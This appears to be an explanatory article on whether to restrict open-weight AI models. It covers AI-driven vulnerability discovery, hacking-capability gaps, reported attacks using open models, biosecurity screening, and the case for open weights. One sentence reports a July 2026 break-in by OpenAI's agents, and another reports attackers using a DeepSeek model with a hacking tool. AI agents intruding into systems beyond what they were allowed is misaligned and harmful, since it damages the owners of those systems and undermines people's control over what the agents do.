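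Anthropic offered the partners $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. The model cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At ten tokens a line, reading a program with 10 million lines of code once would cost about $2,500. Finding possible flaws is therefore cheap, but people still have to confirm each flaw and write a fix, and every owner has to install it. Old routers and other devices whose makers no longer support them may never get a fix.

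The time available to act is shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Home users may have to wait a little longer to run a model like GLM-5.3. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so only the most expensive laptops could hold it, and only after heavy compression.

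Attackers are already using open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

Even if a model explains how to make a dangerous virus, someone who wants to make it still needs the materials, so defences against biological weapons can rely on controlling their supply. Companies that produce DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders. Tse and colleagues give mandatory checks of this kind as an example of how a society can become more resilient to AI. The checks work regardless of which model the customer used or where it ran, but every supplier has to take part,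 because a buyer will look for one that does not check.

### The case for open weights

Restricting release would also take away benefits. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, which a hosted service does not provide. Outsiders can use the weights to check a developer's claims, look for hidden biases and test realistic attacks. They can also adapt a model to a language or profession that large companies neglect.

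Open weights also increase competition. American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheaper than the leading closed models and perform well enough. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding product, Cursor, on a Moonshot AI model. Neither company had to pay to train a large model from scratch.

Local use also keeps private data on the user's own machine, and it works without a reliable internet connection.

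Defenders also benefit from released weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies also has dangers. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that Mythos Preview concentrated power in Anthropic and gave thieves a stronger reason to steal its weights.

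Not all of these benefits require immediate, unrestricted release. A developer can give vetted researchers and security teams early access, as Z.ai did, without publishing the weights. Private and offline use requires a copy on the user's own machine, but many of these users can manage with a model some months behind the frontier. Delaying release of only the few most capable models would therefore preserve much more of these benefits than a general ban.

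Tse and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, with the strictest testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and only light measures for those well below it. But their standard moves as the frontier advances. In a few years, a model as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview may be well below the frontier, but it will be just as dangerous to unpatched software. They acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and suggest that developers regularly review their limits.

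Open weights have strong political support in both the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. The White House defends open weights but opposes covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports that Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. China's government has called for an open-source AI industry with international influence, although it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If only one country withheld its strongest weights, people could still download the other's.
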